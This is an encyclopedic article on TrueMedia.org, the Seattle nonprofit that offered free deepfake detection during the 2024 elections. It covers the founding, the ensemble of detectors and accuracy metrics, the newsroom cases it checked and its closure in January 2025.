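# TrueMedia.org, the nonprofit that offered free deepfake detection in the 2024 elections

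## Why TrueMedia.org was founded in January 2024

TrueMedia.org was a Seattle nonprofit that let people check for free whether a photo, video or audio recording was made by AI. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, started it for the 2024 elections with money from Camp.org, the foundation of Uber co-founder Garrett Camp. The service closed in January 2025. Georgetown University took over the project that December, according to the TrueMedia team there.

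### Deepfakes and the election year

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI to seem real. The word combines "deep learning", the technique behind modern AI, and "fake", as SiliconANGLE noted in *TrueMedia.org aims to use AI to fight political deepfakes* (2024).

People have long doctored political pictures, but by 2023 doing so had become cheaper and required less skill. An Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) carried on 28 December described the coming US presidential election as the first in which anyone could produce a convincing fake in seconds. Meanwhile, the large platforms were doing less about false content. X, Meta and YouTube had together dropped 17 policies against hate and misinformation, by the count of the advocacy group Free Press, and had laid off thousands of staff since 2020, some of them content moderators. Congress and the Federal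 Election Commission were discussing rules for political deepfakes but had finished none, so only a handful of states had restrictions in force.

The many elections scheduled for 2024 made this worse. In an interview, Price's *Start Something with Oren Etzioni* (2024), Etzioni estimated that about two billion people would vote that year, in India, Indonesia, Pakistan, the European Union and elsewhere.

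Political deepfakes were already circulating before TrueMedia.org was founded. In 2023, a fake video in which Senator Elizabeth Warren seemed to call for barring Republicans from voting drew about 189,000 views on X in a week, even though the platform had labelled it as altered. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, AI-made recordings circulated in which a liberal candidate, who went on to lose, appeared to discuss rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. Etzioni often cited the Slovak case. At a conference in October 2024 (transcript published as Madrona's *IA Summit 2024*), he called the recording arguably a key factor in the result but left open whether it had decided the outcome. The timing is only weak evidence that the recording caused the defeat, and nobody had better evidence.

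The American case came on 21 January 2024, two days before the Democratic primary in New Hampshire. Thousands of likely Democratic voters answered the phone and heard what sounded like President Biden telling them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined the political consultant Steve Kramer for the calls, describes how he arranged them. Kramer wrote a script that included the word "malarkey" because people associate it with Biden. He emailed it at 8:57 on a Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a street magician by Kramer's account, who ran it through ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. By 7:12 the next evening, a calling firm had placed 9,581 calls, each showing the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was running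 a write-in campaign for Biden.

The $6 million fine was for falsifying the caller ID, an offence that does not depend on what the caller says, so the call could have broken that law without a cloned voice. No one knows how many voters stayed at home. Etzioni later put the number of recipients in the tens of thousands, but acknowledged that there were no figures on the effect. The episode did show that a usable fake of a sitting president's voice could be made for $150 in an hour and a quarter.

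### Etzioni's change of mind

Etzioni was an unlikely person to raise this alarm. He was the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research lab in Seattle founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and ran it from 2013 until late 2022, according to his University of Washington page. He had also founded and sold several companies. In his essays from the mid-2010s, he mostly reassured readers about AI, as in a 2014 essay titled *AI Won't Exterminate Us – It Will Empower Us*. In 2017 he argued in the New York Times for regulating AI. He still called himself an optimist in 2024, but when asked what had changed, he said that the technology had started working and that people can misuse a tool that works.

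Forgery entered his writing in May 2018. Google had just shown Duplex, an assistant that booked appointments by phone in a voice people could take for human. Etzioni and Schoenick (2018), in *Google's lifelike new assistant opens up a creepy Pandora's box*, set it beside two other novelties, an AI-generated video of Barack Obama and the face-swapped pornography that had made the word "deepfake" known. Their remedy was a legal one: any AI should declare itself, and anything it produces should carry a label. The comparison was with mandatory labels on genetically modified food. In March 2019 Etzioni came back to the subject in the Harvard Business Review, under the title *How Will We Prevent AI-Based Forgery?*

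A label helps only if the forger attaches it or someone else can recognise the forgery without it. A consultant who fakes a phone number will not label the fake voice either. The 2018 proposal therefore left a gap that a detector might fill. A detector is a program that scores how likely a piece of media is to be a deepfake.

Etzioni has said he turned to deepfake detection after a meeting on 20 June 2023, when Biden met AI experts at a San Francisco hotel. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, listed Etzioni among the participants, with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. In the few minutes open to the press, Biden named disinformation as one of several risks, along with privacy and bias (*Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Etzioni says he went in to pitch an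 exciting idea and came out very scared about deepfakes. He has also said that the subject was not his focus before then, though his articles of 2018 and 2019 show that it wasn't new to him. The meeting probably made him feel he should do something about it, with a close election seventeen months away.

He then looked at what tools existed and found what he called a "desert." Intelligence agencies and big corporations could buy detection tools, but election officials and reporters on deadline had almost nothing. Academics had published detection models, including a set funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but users had to download and assemble them.

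In December 2023, an Associated Press story quoted Etzioni, introduced as an AI expert and professor emeritus, as saying, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation." He added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. His examples were a video of Biden being rushed to hospital, a candidate saying things the candidate never said, a run on the banks, and bombings that never took place. He based the forecast on cheap tools, weak moderation and a divided electorate, not on a count of deepfakes. Work on the detector began that same month. A year later, Etzioni conceded that the tsunami had not come.

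### Founding and funding

In *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*, Aerin Kim, the project's first machine-learning engineer and later the head of that team, says development began in December 2023 and produced a first working product three months later. She also names Camp as the only donor for the first year. The New Hampshire call came after the engineers had started work, so it cannot have prompted the project, though it gave Etzioni his best illustration.

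The public announcement came on 31 January 2024, ten days after the call. (The copy on the organisation's site, *Announcing TrueMedia.org* (2024), is dated May, but reporters covered the news in January.) In it, the founders repeated the forecast, now as a "tsunami of disinformation". They said that disinformation used to require a state's budget but no longer did because of generative AI, which opened the way to what they called disinformation terrorism.

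GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, interviewed Etzioni that week and reported that TrueMedia.org planned to release a free web tool by the end of March, first for journalists, fact-checkers and online influencers, and later in the year for everyone. Users would upload a file and get back the likelihood that AI had manipulated it, with an explanation. The tool would combine existing detectors with new ones built by the team, and four detection companies, Hive, Clarity, Reality Defender and Sensity, had signed on as partners. Others had already tried to detect deepfakes, but Etzioni argued that a narrow focus on politics and the people he had gathered would help TrueMedia.org make more progress, faster.

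Some of those people came with him from the Allen Institute, including James Allard, who left his job as chief operating officer there to run TrueMedia.org's operations. The scientific advisers included Siwei Lyu, who directs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, and Renée DiResta, who studied online manipulation at Stanford. The organisation stayed small. GeekWire reported that the engineering team had about 15 people, including volunteers and interns, when the organisation announced its closure a year later. Kim said Michael Bayne built the whole back end without pay. Some of the machine-learning engineers had been students a semester earlier.

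GeekWire called TrueMedia.org a multimillion-dollar project but gave no figure for Camp's gift. The nonprofit's 2024 tax return shows revenue of $3.1 million and expenses of $2.7 million, according to Lucidodata's *How TrueMediaorg's pay compares*. Siviq, another site that republishes such filings, lists $1.15 million in spending on salaries and benefits and $1.53 million on everything else, with $464,977 left at the end of the year. If Camp was the only donor that first year, as Kim says, nearly all of the revenue presumably came from him.

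Cause IQ's *Truemediaorg* lists the organisation as a 501(c)(4), the American tax category for "social welfare" groups, which may lobby more freely than ordinary charities. TrueMedia.org nevertheless presented itself as nonpartisan, by which it meant that its tool would assess only whether AI had made or changed an item and would leave others to decide if the item was misleading, satirical or harmful. Etzioni said the group did not even do fact-checking, though he granted that an organisation from Seattle would attract suspicion anyway. Because of this restriction, the tool could not flag a genuine clip with a false caption, which deceives people just as well as a deepfake.

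When the first version came out on 2 April 2024, the New York Times profiled Etzioni as a one-time optimist who was taking on election deepfakes. GeekWire reported the same day that the profile included a picture of him in hospital that he had made with an AI tool. The picture repeated his December example, with himself in place of Biden.

The homepage had a clock counting down to 5 November. When asked in January what would happen after that, Etzioni said the project first had to prove itself, both by how accurate its assessments were during the election cycle and by how much effect they had.

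### What it means for a detector to be accurate

The first of those tests is less simple than it sounds because a detector outputs a score, here from 0 to 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as "fake". The following example uses ten invented items, five of them deepfakes, and a threshold of 0.5.

| Item | Truth | Score | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
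| Cloned voice of a candidate | Fake | 0.95 | Fake | Correct |
| Generated photo of an arrest | Fake | 0.90 | Fake | Correct |
| Blurry phone video of a rally | Real | 0.60 | Fake | False alarm |
| Face-swapped interview | Fake | 0.55 | Fake | Correct |
| Compressed news clip | Real | 0.45 | Real | Correct |
| Speech with one altered sentence | Fake | 0.40 | Real | Miss |
| Retouched campaign portrait | Real | 0.35 | Real | Correct |
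| Generated crowd scene | Fake | 0.30 | Real | Miss |
| Press photo | Real | 0.10 | Real | Correct |
| Studio recording | Real | 0.05 | Real | Correct |

*Accuracy* is the share of all items, real and fake, that the detector labels correctly, which is seven of ten, or 70%. *Precision* is the share of items labelled fake that really are fake, which is three of four, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of all the fakes that the detector catches, which is three of five, or 60%. The *false positive rate* is the share of real items that it wrongly labels fake, which is one of five, or 20%.

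Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm, but the detector then catches only two of the five fakes. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all five but also flags three of the five real items as fake. Accuracy is 70% at both settings, as it was at 0.5, so it would not help anyone choose between them. A newsroom that has to avoid calling genuine footage fake would want 0.7, while someone monitoring for anything suspicious might want 0.25.

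Another measure, *AUC* ("area under the curve"), does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. The table has 25 possible pairs of a fake and a real item, and the fake scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUC is 0.76. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

Precision and accuracy also depend on the share of items that are fake. Suppose the same detector, set back to 0.5, is run on five fakes and 95 real items, which is closer to what people see in an ordinary feed. It still catches three fakes, but it also flags 20% of the real items, or 19, as fake. Only three of its 22 flags are right, so precision falls to 14%, while accuracy rises to 79%. A program that labeled everything real would be 95% accurate without catching any fakes.

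Kim, an insider, describes the same trade-off. Compression and background noise, which are very common on social media, made the detectors more likely to flag genuine material as fake, which she thought undermined trust in the tool. Lowering the sensitivity made the models miss real signs of manipulation, such as lip movements that didn't match the audio.

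## How the detection service worked

TrueMedia.org tried to reduce this trade-off by running many detectors, together called an ensemble, on each item and combining their scores into one verdict.

### Who could use it

When the tool came out on 2 April 2024, people needed an invitation to use it. *How OctoAI is Helping TrueMedia to Combat Deepfakes* (Carambio, 2024) reported a month later that media outlets, government officials and fact-checkers could get invitations and use the tool for free. Etzioni told GeekWire that he wanted people to start using it quickly, but he restricted access partly to keep adversaries from learning how to get deepfakes past it. Invited users could share links to the assessments, so a fact-checker could show readers the result.

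TrueMedia.org also signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft in April, in which they agreed to share data and resources and work together on detection models. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab handled the company's part, according to the statement *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024). The statement announced that the tool was open to everyone from 18 September, seven weeks before the US election. Etzioni had already counted the general public among the users in a June interview, but the team's research paper, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also dates public use from September.

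Once the tool was open to the public, a forger could upload a draft, check its scores and revise it until they fell, which was the danger Etzioni had cited in April. But a tool reserved for newsrooms helped voters only if a newsroom checked the clip they were looking at.

### From a link to a set of scores

During the June interview for Marketplace's *Deepfake detectors promise to tell truth from AI-generated fiction. Do they work?* (2024), the reporter Lily Jamali tested the tool live on a fake video she had found on YouTube. In the video, Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, seemed to drop out of the Republican primary.

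Users could submit a video by pasting a link to a social media post, uploading a file of up to 100 megabytes, or tagging TrueMedia.org's bot, @truemediabot, in a reply to a post on X. Videos could be at most 90 seconds long, and TrueMedia.org had a tool for trimming longer ones, according to *TrueMedia.org is the easiest way to spot deepfakes in 2024* (2024), a review on a small site about AI tools. The terms of service barred nude images and images of children. TrueMedia.org acknowledges in its *FAQ* that this excluded schools dealing with fake nudes of their pupils. Under the terms, nothing users shared would stay private, and TrueMedia.org and its partners could use it, which gave reporters a reason not to upload leaked, unpublished recordings.

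People could mention the bot under a post on X to have it analyzed, without copying a link. Michael Langan, a former Allen Institute engineer, wrote the bot as two loops that ran side by side. One checked X every five minutes for new mentions under posts with media and submitted what it found for analysis. The other checked every five seconds for finished analyses and posted a reply, worded according to whether the result was low, uncertain or high. Kim says the bot was also the team's easiest way to gather suspected deepfakes for its test set.

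A link leads to a web page, but detectors need the media file on that page. Platforms embed media in different ways, such as a plain address, a player script or an encrypted stream, and some show it only to logged-in users. Michael Bayne wrote a separate program to retrieve the files, with an extractor for each major platform. For lesser-known sites, it used yt-dlp, an open-source downloader. Kim ranks Bayne's program among the most important parts of the service. She had met startups that could not solve the problem and made their users upload files by hand.

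The extractor did not end up supporting YouTube, a large gap for a service meant to catch political video. The *FAQ* lists YouTube among the accepted sources, but *Media URL Resolver*, the team's notes published with the extractor's code, rules it out because YouTube stops third parties from downloading its videos. The two probably date from different times, since Kim says the team later dropped YouTube because of its strict terms of service. By October 2024, users had to download a YouTube video with another tool and upload it.

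The service sent each file to every detector suited to its media type, and the detectors ran in parallel. The DeSantis video went through ten, five for the voice and five for the face. Etzioni said an analysis took a minute or two, while the October review reports one to five minutes.

Most of the detectors were commercial models run by outside companies. By the launch, AI or Not had joined the four companies that had signed on in January. OctoAI, which GeekWire also listed, hosted TrueMedia.org's own models and did not supply a detector. When Chandra and colleagues tested the December 2024 versions of the partners' products, Clarity, one of the original four, was no longer on the list, and Pindrop, Hiya and Fraunhofer had joined it. The seven companies had 22 models, six for video, eight for audio and eight for images. On its page *How it works*, TrueMedia.org promised results from "dozens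 of AI detectors." The whole collection was about that large, but no single item went through all of it. Users paid nothing, but the companies charged so much per query that the team could not afford to run all 22 models on its full test set.

The results page sorted the scores into four groups:

| Group | What its detectors checked for |
|---|---|
| Face manipulation | Swapped, blended or re-enacted faces |
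| Generated AI | Output of particular image generators, such as DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL |
| Visual noise | Odd variation in pixels or colour left behind by generation or editing |
| Audio | Traces of a cloned or altered voice |

These are the groups in the *FAQ*. The layout seems to have changed over the year, because the October reviewer saw groups for faces, voices and "semantic inconsistencies." The last group presumably held the detectors that judge whether the content makes sense.

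### How the scores became a verdict

Etzioni came up with the method for combining the scores. Kim describes it as a vote among the models for each type of media, based on each model's confidence. She does not give the formula. The notes published with the web application's code, *deepfake-app*, mention internal tools for evaluating and adjusting the ensemble, so the formula probably changed over time.

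One simple rule of this kind would weight each vote by how far its score is from 0.5, the score that favors neither real nor fake. The rule and the scores below are invented to show the effect.

| Detector | Score | Vote | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | Fake | 0.47 |
| B | 0.93 | Fake | 0.43 |
| C | 0.48 | Real | 0.02 |
| D | 0.45 | Real | 0.05 |
| E | 0.40 | Real | 0.10 |

By simple majority, the verdict on this item would be "real", three votes to two. With the weights, the votes for "fake" add up to 0.90 and the votes for "real" to 0.17, so the verdict is "fake". Weighting suits deepfakes because many detectors cover only one kind of forgery. If a forger has cloned a voice but left the picture unaltered, the face detectors have nothing to find, and their uncertain scores should not outweigh a strong score from a voice detector.

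Such a rule is only as reliable as the match between the detectors' confidence and their accuracy. One detector that is wrong but very confident can outweigh several that are right but unsure. Etzioni told Marketplace that users were getting "a kind of roomful of experts", but detectors trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

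The tool gave users its verdict in words. In April it labelled a fake video of Ukraine's top security official "highly suspicious". In June it showed the same words in red above the DeSantis video and reported "substantial evidence of manipulation", with 100% confidence for both the voice and the face. Etzioni said that when all the models gave such high confidence, a user could be "virtually certain". This was more a demonstration than a test, because the video had been online for months and Jamali already knew it was fake.

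By October the service had three verdicts: "little evidence" of manipulation, "uncertain" and "substantial evidence". The first is appropriately weaker than "real", since a detector that finds no traces of manipulation may have missed them. A reviewer that month got "little evidence" for genuine footage of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and "uncertain" for a few videos on which the detectors disagreed. According to the review, human analysts sometimes corrected the automatic results.

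The middle verdict, "uncertain", eases the trade-off between false alarms and misses by leaving some items undecided. If scores above 0.7 count as fake, scores below 0.25 count as real, and everything between counts as uncertain, the detector makes no mistakes on the ten invented items in the earlier table, but it leaves six of them undecided. A journalist on deadline may well prefer that to a wrong answer. An accuracy figure for such a tool also depends on how one counts the undecided items.

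### The in-house models

Kim's team started by running every deepfake detector it could find on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The engineers kept a few promising ones, trained them further on new examples and tested them on users' uploads. Real deepfakes with reliable labels were scarce, so the engineers also used AI generators to make training examples, such as faces in poor light or with particular expressions.

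Sources differ on the number of in-house models. Kim writes that eight were in service but describes only six. The notes published with the code, *TrueMedia.org ML Models Collection*, list those six and a reverse image search, which makes seven.

For images, the team first tried DIRE, which uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023) ran this process in reverse to turn an image into noise, then ran it forwards to rebuild the image. The DIRE of an image is the absolute difference between the original and the rebuilt copy at each pixel. If the image came from a diffusion model, the copy is close to the original because such a model can produce that kind of image. A photograph usually changes more. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on these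 difference images to separate the two.

DIRE needs at least 40 runs of the diffusion model for every image, and Kim's team found it far too slow in service. *DistilDIRE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a paper that Kim and Etzioni co-wrote, cut this to a single run. Its detector receives the original image and the noise that the diffusion model predicts at the first step. It was trained both to label images correctly and to match the features that a fixed network extracts from the full DIRE image, so it learned to approximate the result of a reconstruction without carrying one out. On the same graphics processor, it was 3.2 times faster than DIRE (2.183 seconds per image against 6.978) and needed about 97% less computation.

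Even so, the team came to prefer a detector that did no reconstruction, perhaps to save computation. In Lim and colleagues' own measurements, an older detector that does not use a diffusion model took 1.687 seconds and less than a two-hundredth of DistilDIRE's computation, although it was much less accurate. If a detector could be accurate with so little computation, there would be little reason to run even one diffusion step.

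UniversalFakeDetect looked like such a detector. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) first took a classifier that others had trained on fakes from one GAN, an older type of image generator, and tested it on images from newer generators. It caught only 3% to 5% of those fakes because it had learned to recognise the traces of GANs and labelled everything without them as real.

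"Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models" uses features that were not trained to tell real images from fake ones. The features come from an unchanged copy of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP turns each image into a list of 768 numbers. A simple classifier then labels the image real or fake, either by copying the label of the most similar image in a labelled collection or by applying a learned weight to each number. Because CLIP's features describe images in general, the classifier depends less on the traces of any one generator.

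Hannah Lee, one of the engineers, fine-tuned this model for TrueMedia.org. Kim reports that it detected deepfakes better than the reconstruction method with much less computation, and concludes that reconstruction was clever but used more computation than necessary. The claim about computation is well supported, but the claim of better detection is less certain because a version that Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned for their 2025 test labelled every image as fake.

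Analysing every frame of a video takes time, since a ten-second clip at 25 frames per second has 250. One commercial partner did this and was slow. The team's best video model, GenConViT, analysed only a sample of frames. In *GenConViT*, Wodajo, Atnafu and Akhtar (2023) designed the model to extract the faces from the frames, then compress and rebuild each one with two different networks. It classifies the video using visual features from both the original and rebuilt faces. The compression is meant to reveal hidden patterns that visible flaws alone would not show.

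GenConViT treats each frame as a separate picture, so it cannot detect a face that looks right in every frame but moves wrongly. The team added two models, FTCN and StyleFlow, to detect such faces. FTCN can combine only a small area of the picture at once, which forced it to learn from changes between frames. StyleFlow summarises the face in each frame as a list of numbers and tracks how they change over time. The numbers tend to vary less in deepfakes than in real footage.

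Two further tools examined the content rather than the signal. One, the transcript-based detector, turned speech into text, and a large language model then judged whether the wording, story and facts were plausible. This method can catch an absurd speech in a perfect voice, but it will miss a cloned voice reading a sensible sentence, and it may flag real speech that sounds absurd, such as Trump's remark about people eating pets. Kim and the published notes describe no other in-house audio model, so the commercial partners apparently analyzed the sound itself.

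The reverse image search used Google's image-recognition service and AI models to check a picture against the web. This can show whether a picture is fake when no analysis of its pixels could. For example, one fake on TrueMedia.org's list showed Kamala Harris with the musician Sean Combs, but the original photograph showed her with the television host Montel Williams.

### Weaknesses the team acknowledged

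Etzioni put the detection rate above 90% in interviews, but he also said the tool made mistakes and told users to keep checking their sources. Many of the mistakes came from poor file quality. Compression and noise caused false alarms, as Kim had found, and low resolution hid the fine details that reveal a fake, such as unnatural skin texture or inconsistent reflections. Etzioni pointed out that a forger can degrade a file in these ways on purpose.

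Editing also caused false alarms, because some detectors treat sudden breaks in the picture, including ordinary cuts, as signs of manipulation. The *FAQ* warns that videos with many quick cuts can trigger a suspicious verdict. It also says results are less reliable for TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts, which are among the formats that users of a social media checker would most want to submit.

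The *FAQ* states that the tool works in all languages, but adds that non-English audio gives "varying results". Chandra and colleagues later tested open-source audio models that they had fine-tuned on the team's data, and found that accuracy was about 7% lower for other languages than for English. Background music, which the team notes forgers commonly add, lowered accuracy by about 18% and made the models miss many more fakes. The service relied on different, commercial audio models, so these figures show only what kinds of recording are hard to classify.

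The video results are more relevant to the service because the models tested were GenConViT, FTCN and StyleFlow. Most video detectors first look for a face and assume that any manipulation is there. When a forger had changed something else, such as an object or the location, accuracy was about 35% lower than on other videos, even after fine-tuning. Videos that mixed real and fake faces also caused problems. Kim wants future detectors to examine every part of the frame.

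## What it found in the 2024 elections and why it closed

The best record of how the tool performed in daily use comes from journalists who quoted its verdicts. That record leans towards successes, because a fact-checker has little reason to publish a result that contradicts the rest of the evidence. The team's own tests found many misses, but nobody seems to have published an example from an election.

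### Fakes and real recordings that journalists checked

On 22 March 2024, gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. NTV, a Russian channel owned by the state-controlled energy company Gazprom, then broadcast a fake interview in which Oleksiy Danilov, Ukraine's top security official, seemed to say that Moscow was "having a lot of fun". According to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024), someone had joined two of Danilov's earlier interviews and laid a fake voice over them. A journalist at BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, confirmed that the voice was AI-generated.

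TrueMedia.org used this video to demonstrate the tool at its launch on 2 April. The tool correctly rated it "highly suspicious", but too late to help anyone, since GeekWire was already calling the video a known fake. The tool also reported 100% confidence that the video contained AI-generated imagery, which is odd if the footage came from real interviews and only the voice was fake. The forger may have altered Danilov's lips to fit the new words, or GeekWire may have described an audio result loosely, but if neither happened, the tool reached the right verdict for a wrong reason.

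The tool was more useful after a gunman shot Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July. Etzioni learned of the shooting when he saw that a journalist from a major news organisation was using TrueMedia.org to check a photograph that seemed to show a bullet in mid-air behind Trump's head. People were sharing the picture without naming the photographer, Doug Mills of the New York Times. It was genuine, and the tool rated it as probably not manipulated, GeekWire reported. Another journalist checked Evan Vucci's Associated Press photograph of Trump raising his fist, and the tool found "little evidence" of manipulation. A false alarm on either photograph could have fed the rumours that the shooting was staged.

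The next day, those rumours were joined by an altered Vucci photograph in which the three Secret Service agents around Trump were grinning. Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, submitted both versions to the tool that evening and got "substantial evidence" of manipulation for the grinning one. Its article, *Secret Service Agents Were NOT Smiling While Escorting Trump To Safety* (2024), opens with that result but also contains a stronger argument, which readers could check without trusting a detector. The flag, the hair and the creases in the clothes closely matched the original, and no other photographer's pictures showed grinning agents.

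The forger's method was less clear. Lead Stories took the result to mean that the forger had used generative AI. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) reported that the tool found substantial evidence of manipulation but could not distinguish AI from ordinary photo editing. Rebelo (2024), in *Forget AI-Generated Images, AI Editing Tools Are Fuelling Disinformation*, thought the most likely source was FaceApp, a phone app that can add a smile to a face. TrueMedia.org told Rebelo that such edits are harder to detect than fully generated pictures because the changes are small. Some of its image models therefore looked for altered regions, whether a person or software had altered them.

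DFRLab found 5,340 mentions of the smiling agents on X between 9 July and 8 August, with 1.94 million views. Nearly half of the mentions came on 14 July, the day Lead Stories published its check, so even a same-day verdict came while the picture was already being widely discussed. A smaller peak followed on 29 July, probably because Meta had admitted that its systems for flagging the altered picture had sometimes flagged the real one.

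Later that month, someone faked a detector's result. On 22 July, President Biden, who had just left the race, phoned in to an event for Kamala Harris's campaign. A video on X then appeared to show a user running the call through a classifier from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, which rated it "very likely" to be AI-generated. The video drew more than 8.1 million views. Fact-checkers at the German broadcaster DW ran the same part of the call through the same classifier and got a 2% likelihood that it was AI-generated (*Viral video claims Biden-Harris call made by AI*, 2024). ElevenLabs explained that the user had tested a different clip from the one heard in the video.

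DW also tried TrueMedia.org's tool, which rated the likelihood of AI use as minimal. DW concluded that the two tools had confirmed the call was real, but a low score cannot establish that. A longer recording was better evidence, because in it Biden stayed on the line and joked with Harris, answering what she had just said.

TrueMedia.org listed a fake Bollywood endorsement of an Indian party among its successes, but GeekWire, which repeated the list in September, gave no details. A better-documented fake appeared in July 2024, after the Indian vote. It was a black-and-white "archival" photograph of the opposition politician Sonia Gandhi with a lit cigarette. People shared one Facebook post of it more than 6,200 times. Rebelo, who works for the Indian fact-checking newsroom BOOM, traced it to a 2012 portrait of a model by the photographer Farzad Sarfarazi. The forger had used Remaker, an online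 face-swapping tool, to put Gandhi's face on the model. TrueMedia.org's tool detected the manipulation.

During the Indian election, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a group that checked material the public sent to a WhatsApp tipline, used both the tool and outside forensic laboratories. Its head, Pamposh Raina, told the news site Context that most of what people sent had been manipulated by simple methods, though some involved AI.

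### What the totals measure

By January 2025, the service had analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips, according to *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025), the notice TrueMedia.org sent its users. That is a little over 200 a day since the April launch. The notice did not give the number of fakes or mention repeat submissions. Even a count of fakes would have been a poor measure of what voters saw, because people mostly check things they already suspect.

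The organisation's other large figure came from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. *TikTok Content Farms Use AI Voiceovers to Mass-Produce Political Misinformation* (Palmer and Huet, 2024) described 41 TikTok accounts in English and French that used AI narration to spread false political stories. The accounts posted 9,784 videos between March 2023 and June 2024 and drew more than 380 million views, an average of about 39,000 per video. One claimed without evidence that the European elections in France were rigged. Seventeen of the accounts regularly posted false pro-Kremlin stories about the war in Ukraine.

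NewsGuard's analysts found the videos by searching for words such as "breaking news" and hashtags such as #Trump, then used TrueMedia.org to confirm their findings. The totals cover everything the accounts posted, and Palmer and Huet do not say how many videos the analysts checked with the tool. The tool could detect a synthetic voice but could not show that a story was false. Many honest videos also use AI narrators that imitate nobody in particular, so the analysts had to judge the scripts themselves. They also noticed that several accounts used identical scripts with different AI voices, which suggested that some were working together.

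Eighteen of the accounts appeared to have enough followers and views to earn money from TikTok's fund for creators, which pays by audience. TikTok had removed 14 of the 41 accounts by 8 July and took down eight more after NewsGuard asked about them, so 19 were still active when the findings came out. NewsGuard (2025) later reported a similar network of 73 accounts, this time with deepfakes of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announcing policies that did not exist.

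TrueMedia.org also tried to test, or at least to dramatise, how well people spot deepfakes without a tool. In June 2024 it released a "deepfake IQ" quiz, which asked players to judge whether ten political images, videos and audio clips were real or fake. The items included Biden with a Second World War veteran, Trump at the Manhattan courthouse, and the New Hampshire robocall. After each response, the quiz gave the correct answer and an explanation, which for a fake might mention that TrueMedia.org had detected substantial evidence of manipulation.

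TrueMedia.org does not seem to have published the quiz players' scores. The only result on record is from a GeekWire reporter, who got eight out of ten, mistaking one manipulated image for real and one real video for fake, and admitted to guessing on a couple. Someone guessing on every question would get eight or more right about 5% of the time. Etzioni said the main aim, apart from publicity for TrueMedia, was to wake people up. The quiz ends with an invitation to sign up for the detector, which suits that aim better than it suits research.

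### The tsunami that did not come

Etzioni had forecast a tsunami of misinformation. When he announced the closure in January 2025, he told GeekWire that the tsunami had not happened. There had been plenty of deepfakes, he said, "but not quite at the level that we expected".

Others who had worried about deepfakes agreed. In a review of the year on Michigan Public (2024), Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, described the nightmare as a bombshell image or recording released the day before the election, on the day itself or the day after. None appeared. Perhaps the alarm helped to prevent it. PolitiFact counted sixteen states that passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and the $6 million fine for the New Hampshire calls may have deterred other consultants, though neither the laws nor the fine would do much to deter a forger in another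 country.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had not expected a tsunami of deepfakes. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no attempt to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Those included parodies, chatbots that got election questions wrong, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making the same content without AI, using actors or photo editors, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

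This evidence suggests that the cost of making fakes had hardly stopped anyone before AI removed it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the hard part of misinformation is distributing it, and that it mostly reaches people who already want to believe it. They cite other counts in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or staging, far outnumbered deepfakes. The ratio was seven to one in the News Literacy Project's collection from the US election, and more than twenty to one in Bangladesh.

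Their 78 cases are a small sample of what journalists happened to notice, and they say the database may have many gaps. A list by the German Marshall Fund, which started a few months earlier, had 133 entries. TrueMedia.org's own test set contained 964 fake videos, by Kim's count, though far from all of them concerned elections. The estimates are also for the cost of a single fake. A few hundred dollars is little for one video but a lot for each of 9,784, and the TikTok accounts depended on volume.

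The labels in such lists are also uncertain. Kapoor and Narayanan found that WIRED's database had wrongly marked a video with a hired actor as AI-generated. They also mention a video that used actors to accuse Harris of a hit-and-run. TrueMedia.org's homepage listed what looks like the same video, about an accident in 2011, among its deepfakes. If it is the same video, either the tool or whoever compiled the list mislabeled it.

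Etzioni conceded the point but said society was still "not prepared for a large-scale, concerted, generative AI attack", and that one could still come even though none had in 2024. His argument is partly fair, because the number of ordinary deepfakes is little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. But it also means that an election without such an attack could never prove him wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people had issued similar warnings before the 2020 election and after the release of new AI models in 2019 and 2023.

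Etzioni feared an attacker who would hide, which is different from a campaign openly using AI in advertising it wants people to see. In Kapoor and Narayanan's collection, candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to want better campaign material rather than to mislead voters.

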